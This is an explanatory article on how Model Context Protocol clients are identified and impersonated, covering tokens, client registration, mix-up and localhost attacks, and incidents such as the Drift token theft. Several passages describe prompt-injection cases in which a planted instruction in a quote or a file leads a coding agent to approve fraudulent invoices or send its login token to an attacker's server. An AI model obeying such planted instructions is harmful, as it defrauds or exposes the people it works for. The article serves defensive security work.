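# Identity and impersonation of MCP clients in systems of many agents

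## MCP clients and what it means to impersonate one

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which AI applications use outside tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and the US National Security Agency's guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard for communication between AI services. A program that offers tools over MCP may take requests from thousands of callers, and a single request can open a customer's records or move money. Client impersonation happens when an outsider gets such a program to accept the outsider's requests as if they came from a legitimate caller.

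*Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Narajala and Habler, April 2025) lists "attackers posing as legitimate clients to gain unauthorized access" first among its threats to MCP clients. The entry came from threat modelling, in which analysts examine a design layer by layer for what could go wrong, so it is a prediction from the design, not a count of attacks. The paper lists the reverse threat, a malicious server posing as a legitimate one, separately.

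For example, a manufacturer might use a purchasing agent, an AI application that orders parts with little supervision. The agent needs 500 pump seals, so it asks a supplier's AI agent for a quote. It then calls an invoice server, which an invoicing company runs for many buyers and suppliers, and approves the invoice that matches the quote. Approval triggers payment. A purchasing manager at the manufacturer set up the agent and is responsible for what it buys. The agent calls the invoice server over MCP. It could request the quote over Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents that Google introduced in April 2025.

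### Hosts, clients and servers

The purchasing agent is a *host*, the AI application that runs the model. A host contains one or more *MCP clients*, the components that communicate with outside programs. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), each client communicates with exactly one *MCP server*, a program that offers tools, data and prompts. The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation gives the code editor Visual Studio Code as an example of a host. It creates one client object when it connects to a remote error-tracking server and another when it connects to the local file server.

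In this design, the host also keeps the full conversation history and sends each server only what it needs for the task. This is good for privacy, but the invoice server has to assess a caller from the request alone.

MCP has two standard transports. *stdio* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) defines the local one, in which the client launches the server as a subprocess on the same machine, writes requests to the server's standard input and reads replies from its standard output. The caller's identity is rarely in doubt, since normally only the program that started the server can write to that input. An impostor would first have to run code on the machine, and someone who can do that usually already has the access they would gain by impersonating the client.

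By contrast, under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server runs as an independent process at a web address, and every client message is its own HTTP POST. Anyone who can reach the address can send one. The specification recommends, but does not require, that servers authenticate all connections. It does require them to validate the Origin header, which identifies the site a browser request came from, because a hostile web page could otherwise reach an MCP server on the visitor's own computer.

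### One tool call

Before its first call the client normally sends a `tools/list` request. The invoice server replies with each tool's name, a description and a schema for its arguments, and the host adds these to the tools on offer to the model. Once the quote is in, the model selects a tool, say `approve_invoice`, and fills in an invoice number. At this point nothing has left the host. The host intercepts the model's choice and finds the client that belongs to the invoice server. It may also ask the purchasing manager to confirm: Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. The client then sends something like this:

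```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: invoices.example.com
Mcp-Name: approve_invoice
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "approve_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice": "INV-2041" },
    "_meta": {
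      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
        { "name": "PurchasingAgent", "version": "3.1" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The server checks that the headers match the body, checks the token if it uses tokens, runs the tool and returns a result. If it needs more information first, it returns a list of questions, and the client repeats the call with the answers. The host passes the final result to the model, which continues its task.

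One of the two parts of a request that bear on identity is `clientInfo`, the name the client gives itself. Before the revision of 28 July 2026, client and server opened with a handshake and could then share a session. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of both, and the client now sends its name in the `_meta` field of each request. Clients should include the name but don't have to. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the name is self-reported and the protocol does not verify it. It is for display, logging and debugging, and implementations should not rely on it for security decisions. Any program can write `PurchasingAgent` in that field. The protocol's later working draft keeps the note from *Overview*.

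The July revision also forbids a server from inferring the client's identity from earlier requests on the same connection. Every request must therefore include its own evidence of the client's identity, and the only other possible evidence in the example is the `Authorization` line.

### Authorization is optional

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* makes support for authorization optional. Implementations that support it should follow the specification's rules if they use HTTP. Those that use stdio should not follow these rules, and should instead take credentials from their environment, which is the group of settings a program receives when it starts.

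If the invoice server does use the mechanism, a third party, the *authorization server*, asks the user for consent and issues access tokens. The client first calls the invoice server without a token. The invoice server refuses with status code 401 and points the client to its authorization server. To use the authorization server, the client needs a *client ID*, a public identifier that it gets through one of several registration methods. The client opens the manager's browser at the authorization server. After the manager approves, the client receives a short-lived code through the browser and exchanges it for an access token. The client then sends the token with every request. The invoice server must check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this particular MCP server.

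The result is ordinarily a *bearer token*: it works for whoever presents it, much as a cloakroom ticket does.

In May 2026 the NSA wrote that many MCP implementations omit authentication entirely. It also objected that MCP left each implementer to decide how to link a session to an identity, so someone who hijacked a session could impersonate a legitimate client without detection. The July revision removed protocol-level sessions, which prevents this attack on servers that follow it. Some of the risk remains, because a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now issues an identifier for the client to send back. On a server without authentication, that identifier is a bearer token, according to the Model Context Protocol guidance on such tools.

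### Five answers to "who is calling?"

Even when the invoice server does everything right and the token is valid, there are at least five answers to the question of who is calling, and the request contains information about only some of them.

| Who | In the example | What an ordinary MCP request shows |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The purchasing manager | The account behind the token, if the authorization server ties tokens to users |
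| The client application | The purchasing product, as its vendor ships it | The client ID behind the token, and the unverified `clientInfo` |
| The running instance | The copy now running on one of the manufacturer's machines | Nothing in the MCP fields |
| The model | The trained network that chose `approve_invoice` | Nothing |
| The harness | The software around the model that supplies its tools and instructions and runs its tool calls | Nothing |

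*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) similarly separates the model, the configured agent, the running workload and the authority that a person or organization has delegated, and argues that confusing them leads to mismatched solutions. Its configured agent is close to the harness here. The client application needs its own row because it is what an authorization server registers.

One of these identities can change while another stays the same. Many products run the same model. One configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous instances, and changing its instructions does not change the model. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that work like bearer tokens, and that only 21.9% treat agents as independent holders of an identity. A server that receives a shared key cannot distinguish the purchasing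 agent from any other program at the same company using that key.

Anyone alleging impersonation therefore needs to specify what is being impersonated. An employee who logs in as themselves but runs a home-made script under the purchasing product's client ID impersonates the application, not the user. A vendor that secretly substitutes a cheaper model misrepresents the model, but everything else in the table remains true.

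### Claims, checks and keys

*Identification* is a caller's claim about who it is, such as the name a client gives in `clientInfo`. *Authentication* tests that claim against evidence. *Authorization* determines what the caller may do. The distinction matters especially with bearer tokens, because a token can be enough to authorize a request without making clear who sent it.

*Delegation* is acting for another party while remaining identifiable as oneself. If the manager delegates invoice approval to the purchasing agent, the invoice server's log can show that the agent acted for the manager. If the agent uses the manager's password instead, the log shows only the manager, and nobody can later tell which of the two approved a given payment. Even though the agent had permission, the server cannot distinguish this from impersonation.

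Most strong authentication relies on pairs of keys. A program generates a *private key*, which it keeps secret, and uses it to compute a *public key*, which it can share with anyone. Computing the private key from the public key is infeasible with a sound algorithm and present computers. To sign a message *m*, the program computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). Anyone can then run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the private key produced *s* for exactly that message. Changing one digit of the invoice number makes the check fail. The signature does not reveal the private key, so the caller can prove it has the secret without disclosing it, which is impossible with a password or a bearer token. An eavesdropper could still copy an old signature and resend it, so the signed message has to include something fresh, such as the time or a random number the verifier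 has just chosen. A successful check shows which key signed the message, but not who owns the key or whether the owner still has sole control of it.

### Four ways in

An outsider who wants the invoice server to accept a request has four broad routes.

In a *stolen credential* attack, the attacker finds the purchasing agent's access token, perhaps in a log file, and sends it from another machine. Because the token is genuine, such requests "appear legitimate to resource servers", according to an earlier Model Context Protocol specification. Here, the resource server is the MCP server that accepts the token.

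An attacker can make a *false claim of identity* without stealing anything. They either write the purchasing product's name into `clientInfo` or register their own program under that name and wait for a manager to approve it. In the second case, the authorization server relies on the false name and issues the attacker a valid token.

With an *unchecked caller*, the fault lies with the server. It asks for no token, accepts one meant for a different server, or receives the request through a chain of agents in which the original requester's identity has been lost. The attacker may not have to pretend to be anyone. Early MCP was open to this by design. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) note in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* that the protocol's first version had no authentication mechanism.

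The remaining route is a *taken-over client*, where the real purchasing agent makes the call with its own credentials but in the attacker's interest. The attacker may have broken into the machine, or the supplier agent's quote may contain a planted instruction to approve a second invoice from an unrelated company, and the model follows it.

It is debatable whether a taken-over client counts as impersonation. Impersonation means that one party passes for another, and no one does that when the model follows a planted instruction. The call comes from the right program on the right machine, under a token the manager consented to, so every identity check correctly passes. Replacing the bearer token with the best available key-based proof would change nothing. In classifying threat sources, Anbiaee and colleagues likewise separate malicious people who seek unauthorized access from legitimate agents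 that attackers have compromised.

On the other hand, the invoicing company cares about a client's name only because it needs to know whether the manufacturer wants this invoice paid, and the request falsely indicates that it does. As after a token theft, the money is gone and the log names the manufacturer. Otsuka and colleagues define an AI agent's identity as a continuing relationship between what someone declares the agent to be and what observers see it do, which would support treating the two cases alike. By that standard, an agent that pays a thief's invoices has lost its identity even though it still has its credentials. But so has an agent that merely makes a mistake, or one whose vendor recently changed the model. Otsuka and colleagues also note that the same model can give different outputs for the same input. Some mismatch between declaration and conduct will therefore nearly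 always appear.

Separating the five meanings of "who is calling" narrows the disagreement. If the attacker swaps the harness for malicious code that uses the original keys, the new code impersonates the harness, and evidence about the running program could in principle expose it. If the attacker only plants text in a quote, the user account, application, instance, model and harness are all genuine. Only the delegation is false, because the agent presents the approval as the manager's business when it is someone else's. This is more accurately called "misuse of a genuine identity", and stronger proof of identity will not catch it, though a confirmation prompt might if the manager reads it. The invoice server receives only the request, though it may also have a record showing that this client has never paid that company before.

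## Impersonation with stolen tokens and keys

On a server that uses MCP's authorization, everything the server can verify about a caller comes from one line of the request:

```http
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
```

Model Context Protocol's June 2025 revision already required this header in every HTTP request from client to server, even within one session. When the invoice server checks the access token, it examines only the string itself. If a thief copies the token and sends it from a laptop in another country, the checks give the same results and the invoice gets paid. The thief doesn't need to guess a password or imitate any software. A sender-constrained token works only together with a private key, so a copy of the token alone would fail, but ordinary MCP tokens are not sender-constrained.

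An API key is usually worse to lose, because it often has no expiry date and may open a whole account.

The server's logs may not reveal the impersonation either. The security company Mitiga captured a token for Atlassian, a maker of project-tracking software, and used it through Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code (*Stealing MCP Tokens in Claude Code*, 2026). Atlassian's audit log then showed a real user and an Anthropic network address, just as it would for normal use.

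### Where credentials leak

HTTPS encrypts the header in transit, so thieves mostly steal tokens at either end of the connection or trick the client into connecting to the wrong server.

Leaks through *configuration files* are the easiest to count. Claude Code asks the user before it runs most shell commands. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it can save the exact command, including any password in it, in a project settings file. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), the software security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub, and 1,122 of them held at least one secret. Most of these secrets were not MCP tokens. They included 379 database passwords, 42 tokens for code-hosting and package services, and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. In half of the affected repositories, the file had been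 public for at least 217 days. Deleting the file doesn't help much because git keeps old versions, where Apiiro found 734 more secrets. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, though one company confirmed that its key had been live.

Agents also keep tokens on the user's machine on purpose, so that the user doesn't have to log in every time. Silverfort's *Skipping the lock* reports that Claude Code stores them in a plain text file on Linux and Windows. On macOS it uses the system's encrypted store, but in the version Silverfort tested, any program running under the user's account could read the entry without a prompt. The entry also contained the tokens for any MCP servers the user had connected. Anthropic's desktop app stores its secrets so that macOS asks for the user's password before another program can read them.

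*Environment variables* usually hold the credentials of local servers, as Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends. A program normally passes its environment to every program it starts, so a malicious add-on can read a key meant for something else. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) showed in *Caught in the Hook* that a malicious code repository could also use project settings, including environment variables, to steal the Anthropic API key of a user who opened it in Claude Code. They reported this to Anthropic and worked with its security team.

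*Logs and caches* can expose tokens on the server. A server has to read each token to check it, and if it is configured to log full request headers, every call writes a working token to the log. Companies often copy logs to monitoring systems that many more people can read. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* lists tokens cached or logged on servers as a source of theft, and requires both clients and servers to store tokens securely.

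With *redirected traffic*, the client itself sends the token to the attacker. In Mitiga's demonstration, malicious code on the user's machine changed the address that Claude Code had stored for an MCP server. Requests then went through the attacker's machine first, while the user still saw a working integration. Encryption does not protect the token, because the attacker's machine is one end of the encrypted connection.

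Anthropic ruled both Mitiga's and Silverfort's reports out of scope. It told Silverfort that it fully trusts programs running under the same user account, so a barrier between them would add no meaningful protection. Mitiga calls the ruling on its own report defensible, and the ruling has some merit, because code running on the purchasing manager's machine can already do most of what the manager can. But a copied token keeps working from elsewhere after the machine is cleaned or switched off. Anthropic has since told Silverfort that it is tracking tighter access to the macOS entry as a worthwhile extra layer of defence. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that getting into a company's machines is becoming easier. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards disabled, compromised a hardened simulated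 company network without human help in every completed run.

### Salesloft Drift, Moltbook and a planted file

The largest documented theft of an AI agent's tokens involved Drift, a chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Drift used OAuth tokens to access its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. This connection did not use MCP, but MCP's authorization builds on the OAuth standard, and the tokens worked in the same way. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott, reports Salesloft's confirmation that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens.

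According to Google's account in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thieves used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for further credentials, such as cloud access keys and passwords. On 9 August they also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens on 20 August. If the thieves had taken the tokens by the end of June, they had access for at least 51 days.

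The attackers do not seem to have tried hard to look like Drift, but valid tokens were enough to give them access. Google's list of warning signs includes addresses on Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and requests labeled as coming from a general-purpose Python library.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed far more credentials, though possibly for a much shorter time. In January 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a database key in the code that the site sends to every visitor. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* points out that such a key is safe to publish if the database has rules about who may read what, but Moltbook's had none. Anyone could therefore read the API keys of all 1.5 million registered agents and use them to post and send messages as any of them, including the best-known ones. Some private messages between agents contained OpenAI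 API keys, so the damage could have spread to accounts outside Moltbook.

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook secured the table of agents' keys 83 minutes later and the last exposed tables by 01:00 the next day. Wiz does not say when the exposure began and reports no malicious use, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same flaw. Anyone who had already copied a key could keep using it after the database was closed, until the site replaced that key.

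The third case began with a real attack, but the token theft happened only in a test. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, from October 2026, describes a text file of instructions aimed at Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that an attacker had planted on a customer's computer. Forever's software stopped the agent before any malicious code ran. The researchers then wrote another file to test whether Claude Code would give away its user's login token. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports that Claude Code followed the instructions in this file about half the time. It redirected its requests, each containing the login token, to a server of the attacker's choosing. Anyone running that server could replay the token and take over the account. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often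 refuses suspicious ones. Forever found it much harder to fool than Codex.

In this kind of attack, the attacker takes over a client and steals a credential, after which they no longer need the client.

### How long a stolen credential works

If a credential lasts for a time *L* and theft is equally likely at any moment of its life, a thief can use it for *L*/2 on average. That is 30 minutes for a one-hour access token and 45 days for a 90-day API key, which is 2,160 times as long. This assumes that the thief starts at once and that nobody revokes the credential early.

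Thieves who find credentials in logs or old files do not use them at once. If the delay *d* is shorter than the credential's lifetime *L*, the average usable time falls to (*L* − *d*)²/2*L*. With a half-hour delay, the one-hour token gives the thief 7.5 minutes on average. With a one-day delay, the token has expired, while the 90-day key still gives about 44 days. Short lifetimes are therefore most effective against leaks that someone has to discover and least effective against a thief reading live traffic. MCP recommends, but does not require, that authorization servers issue short-lived access tokens.

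But a purchasing agent that works through the night can't ask the manager to log in again every hour. The usual solution is a *refresh token*, a second credential that the client sends only to the authorization server, in exchange for a new access token. The Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's home organization, says the July 2026 revision documents how clients can request refresh tokens, and expects long-running work by agents to make such arrangements more common.

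A thief who copies the refresh token can renew access just as the client does, so the 30-minute average no longer applies. The thief keeps access until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it. Twelve days passed between the first known misuse of the Drift tokens and their revocation. Keeping access for that long with one-hour access tokens would take 288 renewals, which a short script can do unattended. Silverfort's theft also worked on a corporate set-up where sessions last about an hour, because whoever holds the copied refresh credential can keep starting new sessions for as long as the user's account stays enabled.

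MCP's main defense against this is *refresh-token rotation*, which it requires for public clients, meaning programs such as desktop applications that cannot keep a secret of their own. Each refresh token works only once, and the authorization server sends a new one with every new access token. Suppose access tokens last an hour and the purchasing agent's current one expires at 11:00. At 10:20 a thief copies both of the agent's tokens, and at 10:59 exchanges the refresh token for a new pair. A minute later the purchasing agent presents the same refresh token. The authorization server cannot determine which of the two callers is the thief, so it cancels the newer refresh token as well, and the manager has to log in again. The thief's last access token may still work until 11:59. Averaged over all possible times of theft, a thief who waits this way gets about 90 minutes of access, 30 from the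 first access token and 60 from the second.

| What the thief copies | What ends the access | Average usable time |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour access token | Expiry | 30 minutes |
| 90-day API key | Expiry | 45 days |
| API key without an expiry date | Someone replaces it | No fixed limit |
| One-hour access token and refresh token, no rotation | Expiry or revocation of the refresh token | No fixed limit if the refresh token does not expire |
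| The same, with rotation, while the real client renews every hour | The client's next renewal, then expiry of the last access token | Up to about 90 minutes |

The last row depends on the real client coming back. If the purchasing agent is idle from Friday evening to Monday morning, the thief has all weekend to use the stolen access. If the manufacturer has retired the agent without revoking its tokens, the alarm may never go off. Rotation also fails against an attacker who still controls the client's traffic. In Mitiga's attack, the malicious code kept restoring the false address, so each new token passed through the attacker's machine. The user has to remove the code before replacing the tokens.

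### Audience restriction and revocation

*Audience restriction* limits where a stolen token works. An MCP client must name the server it wants to use when it requests a token, and each MCP server must reject tokens that were not issued for it. A token from the invoice server's log is useless at the manufacturer's parts catalogue, and a malicious MCP server can't take the tokens it receives and use them at an honest one. For the same reason, an MCP server must not pass a client's token on to another service. The stolen token still works at the invoice server, however. The protection also requires an authorization server that supports it and an MCP server that checks which server each token was issued for.

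*Revocation* cancels a credential before it expires. It is the only one of these measures that can stop a thief who holds a permanent API key, and it is the first step after a leak. Apiiro advises replacing every exposed secret before cleaning up the files. How fast revocation works depends on how the MCP server checks tokens. If the server checks each token with the authorization server, a revoked token can stop working at the next request. Many servers instead verify the authorization server's signature on the token themselves. This is quicker, but a revoked access token then keeps working until it expires, which is a tolerable delay if tokens last an hour.

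The longer delay is usually in noticing the theft. A thief's requests look like the client's own, so the owner may learn of the theft only from its consequences or from an oddity such as one token being used from two machines. By the time Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens, the thieves had spent up to twelve days searching customers' records for other passwords and keys. Revoking the tokens did not disable those other credentials, so each affected company had to find and replace its own exposed ones.

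## How a client registers and how a false one can pass

An attacker without a stolen token can try to get a new one from the authorization server. They need a client ID and a user who approves the request. The resulting token is genuine, and the records behind it show whichever client name the attacker registered or borrowed. How easy this is depends mainly on how the authorization server identifies the client.

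### From the first request to the access token

After the invoice server has refused a call without a token, the purchasing agent's client goes through these steps under the July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol:

1. The refusal includes the address of a metadata file about the invoice server. The client reads this file, which lists one or more authorization servers, and chooses one.
2. It fetches that authorization server's own metadata. This includes the *issuer*, an address that serves as the authorization server's name, and the ways in which clients can register.
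3. It presents a client ID, which it may first have to obtain.
4. It opens the manager's browser at the authorization server. The link contains the client ID, the address of the invoice server and a *redirect address*, to which the browser should deliver the answer.
5. The manager approves on a consent screen that shows the client's name. The authorization server then sends the browser to the redirect address with the short-lived code, which the client exchanges for an access token.

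Because the code travels through the browser, other software may be able to intercept it. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes an intercepted code useless by itself. Before it opens the browser, the client generates a long random string, the *verifier*, and puts only a hash of it in the link:

challenge = SHA-256(verifier)

When the client redeems the code, it also sends the verifier. The authorization server hashes the verifier with SHA-256 and compares the result with the challenge it stored earlier. A thief who has seen both the link and the code still lacks the verifier, because SHA-256 is infeasible to reverse. Model Context Protocol has required PKCE for all clients since March 2025, and a client must refuse to continue if the authorization server's metadata does not list support for it.

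PKCE checks that the client finishing the flow is the one that began it, but not who that client is. A false client that writes its own authorization link also chooses its own verifier, so it passes the check.

### Three ways to get a client ID

With *pre-registration*, the invoicing company records the purchasing product's name and redirect addresses in advance and issues the product's vendor a client ID, sometimes with a secret. If the product runs on the vendor's machines, it can keep the secret and use it to prove that it is the registered client. A desktop program can't do this, because anyone who downloads it can extract the secret. For such a client, pre-registration shows that the name and redirect addresses on file are correct, but not that the caller is the real program.

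Pre-registration also requires the two companies to know of each other. Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, call this impractical for MCP, where a server may not exist yet when the client ships.

*Dynamic client registration* lets a client register without prior contact. The client sends its name and redirect addresses to a registration endpoint and immediately gets a client ID back. Normally nobody checks the name. MCP's maintainers note on the Model Context Protocol blog that each installation typically gets its own ID, so an administrator may see hundreds or thousands of records for one application. A false record is easy to miss among them.

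Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, describe how an attacker could exploit this on a live server that gives coding tools access to error reports. The attacker registers a client whose redirect address is on their own website, puts the new client ID and this address in a login link, and persuades a victim to click it. The link opens the service's real login page, and the victim approves the request. The authorization server then sends the code to the attacker's website, and the attacker exchanges it for a token to the victim's account. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker wrote the link.

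The July revision requires a client that registers dynamically to declare whether it is a web application or a native one, such as a desktop program. DeCock (2026), in *Hardening OAuth in the newest 2026-07-28 MCP Release Candidate*, gives sample code that uses this declaration to check redirect addresses. The code accepts only HTTPS addresses from web clients, and it lets native clients use unencrypted HTTP only for addresses on the user's own machine. These checks are sensible, but an attacker can pass them by declaring a web application and giving an HTTPS address that the attacker controls.

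A *Client ID Metadata Document* is a small file that the client's vendor publishes on its website. The file's HTTPS address is the client ID. The file contains that address and the client's name and permitted redirect addresses. When a client presents the ID, the authorization server should fetch the file. The Model Context Protocol then requires the server to check that the ID in the file exactly matches the file's address and that the file lists the redirect address in the request.

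HTTPS authenticates the website, so whoever controls the vendor's domain has approved the redirect addresses. An attacker can present the purchasing product's client ID, but if all the redirect addresses for that ID are on the vendor's website, the code still goes to the vendor. The invoicing company can also restrict access to domains it trusts, without contacting any vendor first. The client ID stays the same across authorization servers and installations, which makes the records easier to audit.

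The publisher still chooses the name in the file, so an attacker can register a similar-looking domain and publish a file there with the name "PurchasingAgent". The IETF (2026), which maintains many internet standards, still had the format as a draft in November 2026.

| Method | What it proves about the client | What an impostor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | The authorization server's operator accepted this name and these redirect addresses. A client that can keep a secret can also prove it is the registered one. | Copy a desktop client's public ID |
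| Dynamic registration | Someone sent this name and these redirect addresses | Register any name with a redirect address of their own, unless the server restricts it |
| Metadata document | The owner of the domain published this name and these redirect addresses | Publish a misleading name on another domain, or copy a desktop client's public ID |

### Desktop clients and localhost

A desktop client usually has no website to receive the code, so it briefly runs a small web server on the user's computer and gives a redirect address such as `127.0.0.1:3000/callback`. On every computer, `127.0.0.1` and `localhost` mean "this machine", and 3000 is a port, a numbered channel on which a program listens. The vendor's metadata document can list this address, but the vendor cannot control which program is listening there.

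Carleton and Parecki describe the attack that follows from this. Suppose a malicious program is running on the purchasing manager's computer. It starts the login flow with the purchasing product's public metadata address as its client ID and listens on port 3000 while the real product is not using it. The authorization server fetches the correct document, finds the redirect address on the list and shows the manager the correct product name. When the manager approves, the browser delivers the code to the malicious program. Because that program started the flow, it also has the PKCE verifier, so it receives a token under the purchasing product's client ID even though every check worked as designed.

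The Model Context Protocol specification states that metadata documents cannot by themselves prevent impersonation on localhost. Authorization servers must clearly display the hostname of the redirect address, and should show additional warnings when a client uses only localhost addresses. Carleton and Parecki consider the risk the same as under dynamic registration. Their proposal does not include a full solution, though signed client authentication or attestation of the program could make the attack harder.

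This impersonation matters less if the attacker could get the same access another way. The attacker must first get a program running on the manager's machine, which is why MCP's maintainers rate the effort required as medium, compared with low for an attack that needs only a clicked link and an approval. An attacker who has done that might find it simpler to steal a token that the purchasing product has already saved. But if the manager has never connected the product to the invoice server, there is no token to steal, and impersonation gives the attacker access that they didn't have.

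The attack also defeats lists of approved clients, which Carleton and Parecki expect many server developers to want. If a server admits only the purchasing product, an employee who wants to use a home-made script on it can copy the product's client ID and approve the request personally. This does not require breaking into the machine, and a warning on the consent screen does not help because the employee already knows the client is false.

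### What a consent screen can catch

The consent screen protects users only if the authorization server can trust the client's name and redirect address. With dynamic registration, the client supplies both, so the name is worthless as evidence. The redirect address is still useful because the attacker needs it to be one they control. A manager who sees that approving "PurchasingAgent" will send the code to an unfamiliar website has a reason to stop. hi120ki's *Weaponize the MCP* advises users to check the callback destination as well as the name. In most MCP logins, it notes, the destination is the user's own machine, so a callback to a separate website may be a sign of phishing.

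This works only if the screen shows the address. Zhou and colleagues found that 72 of the 119 servers they tested did not.

The manager can't tell a real client from a false one by a localhost address. A localhost warning appears whenever they connect a legitimate desktop client, so if a malicious program triggers the same warning, seeing it doesn't change the odds that the client is genuine. People also learn to click through a warning that is nearly always a false alarm. The manager's most useful evidence is their own knowledge of whether they have just asked the purchasing product to connect to something. An unexpected request is suspicious, but a malicious program could wait until the manager is setting up a connection.

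The manager must also judge the permissions, with the same click that settles who the client is. If the MCP server doesn't specify which permissions a call needs, the client requests all those listed in the server's metadata. According to the November 2025 specification, clients usually know too little about a particular service to choose, and requesting them all lets the authorization server and the user decide. Under the same specification, the list should contain only the minimum for basic functions.

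Some agents log in on their own behalf rather than a user's. The March 2025 specification gives the example of an agent that checks a shop's stock. This flow has no consent screen, so the authorization server depends entirely on the client's credentials.

A consent screen is reasonably good at catching a login that sends its code to a strange website, if the screen shows the address and the user reads it. But it is a poor way to identify the program running on a computer, because the user has no better evidence of this than the server does.

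### From no rules to issuer validation

MCP's first release, in November 2024, had no authentication requirements for remote servers. In March 2025, MCP added a framework based on OAuth 2.1, the current draft of the OAuth standard. It "strongly" recommended dynamic registration because clients can't know in advance which servers they will connect to. The June 2025 revision required every MCP server that uses authorization to publish metadata pointing to its authorization server, and still recommended dynamic registration. In November 2025, client metadata documents became the recommended method for clients and servers without an existing relationship, and dynamic registration was permitted but no longer recommended. The revision of 28 July 2026 deprecated dynamic registration.

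Deprecated features remain in the specification for at least twelve months, so dynamic registration will stay there until at least July 2027. Clients that support every method should use pre-registration if they have it, then metadata documents, and dynamic registration only as a fallback. An attacker has no reason to follow this order and can use any open registration endpoint that an authorization server still runs, even if every honest client has moved to metadata documents.

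The July revision also addresses *mix-up attacks*, in which a genuine client sends a code to the wrong authorization server. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes them as more common where one client connects to many servers, as in MCP. An ordinary web application often deals with a single authorization server, which its developer chose, but an MCP user can enter the address of almost any MCP server, and that server specifies its own authorization server.

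Suppose the manager connects the purchasing product to a price-comparison server that an attacker runs. The product opens the browser at the attacker's authorization server, which immediately redirects it to the invoicing company's authorization server with a request for access to the invoice server in the product's name. The manager logs in and approves. The code goes to the genuine product, which sends it to the attacker's authorization server, along with the PKCE verifier, because the product started the login there. If the attacker copied the challenge from the original link into the redirected request, the verifier matches, and the attacker can exchange the code and verifier for a token to the invoice server. The invoicing company's records show that it issued this token to the purchasing product.

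The remedy is a parameter called `iss`, short for issuer. The invoicing company's authorization server adds its own issuer address to the response that contains the code. The client compares this address with the issuer it had recorded, in this case the attacker's. The two don't match, so the client must stop before it sends the code anywhere.

Another OAuth defence is to use a different redirect address for each authorization server. Lauber (2026) explains in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* that this doesn't work with metadata documents, because a fixed file can't list an address for every authorization server a client might meet.

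Clients must check `iss` if they receive it, but authorization servers are only advised to send it. If a response lacks `iss`, the client must reject it when the expected server's metadata states that the server sends the parameter, and otherwise continues. In a mix-up attack, the client consults the attacker's metadata, and the attacker can leave that statement out. The manager is then protected only if the invoicing company's server sends `iss`. A future revision of the Model Context Protocol is expected to require servers to send it.

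A related July rule requires clients to store the credentials from each authorization server separately and never use them with another authorization server. Otherwise, a malicious MCP server could direct the client to the attacker's authorization server and get it to send a secret it had received from a different one.

### How live servers perform

In a study that appeared in May 2026, before the July revision, Zhou and colleagues measured how servers handle this in practice. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for machines and services on the public internet, and found 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one an opening MCP message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. In a random sample of 100 of these, one was not an MCP server.

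Of the 7,973 live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth and 2,312 (29.00%) used static tokens or API keys. Some servers are public on purpose, and most of the unauthenticated ones that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one unauthenticated server let anyone who could connect query a company's internal customer database, which held more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

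The researchers then looked for flaws in the OAuth servers. Their method required registering clients automatically, so they kept only the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic registration. Removing 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to need no authentication, 573 that they could not test and 7 that answered login requests without involving a user left 119.

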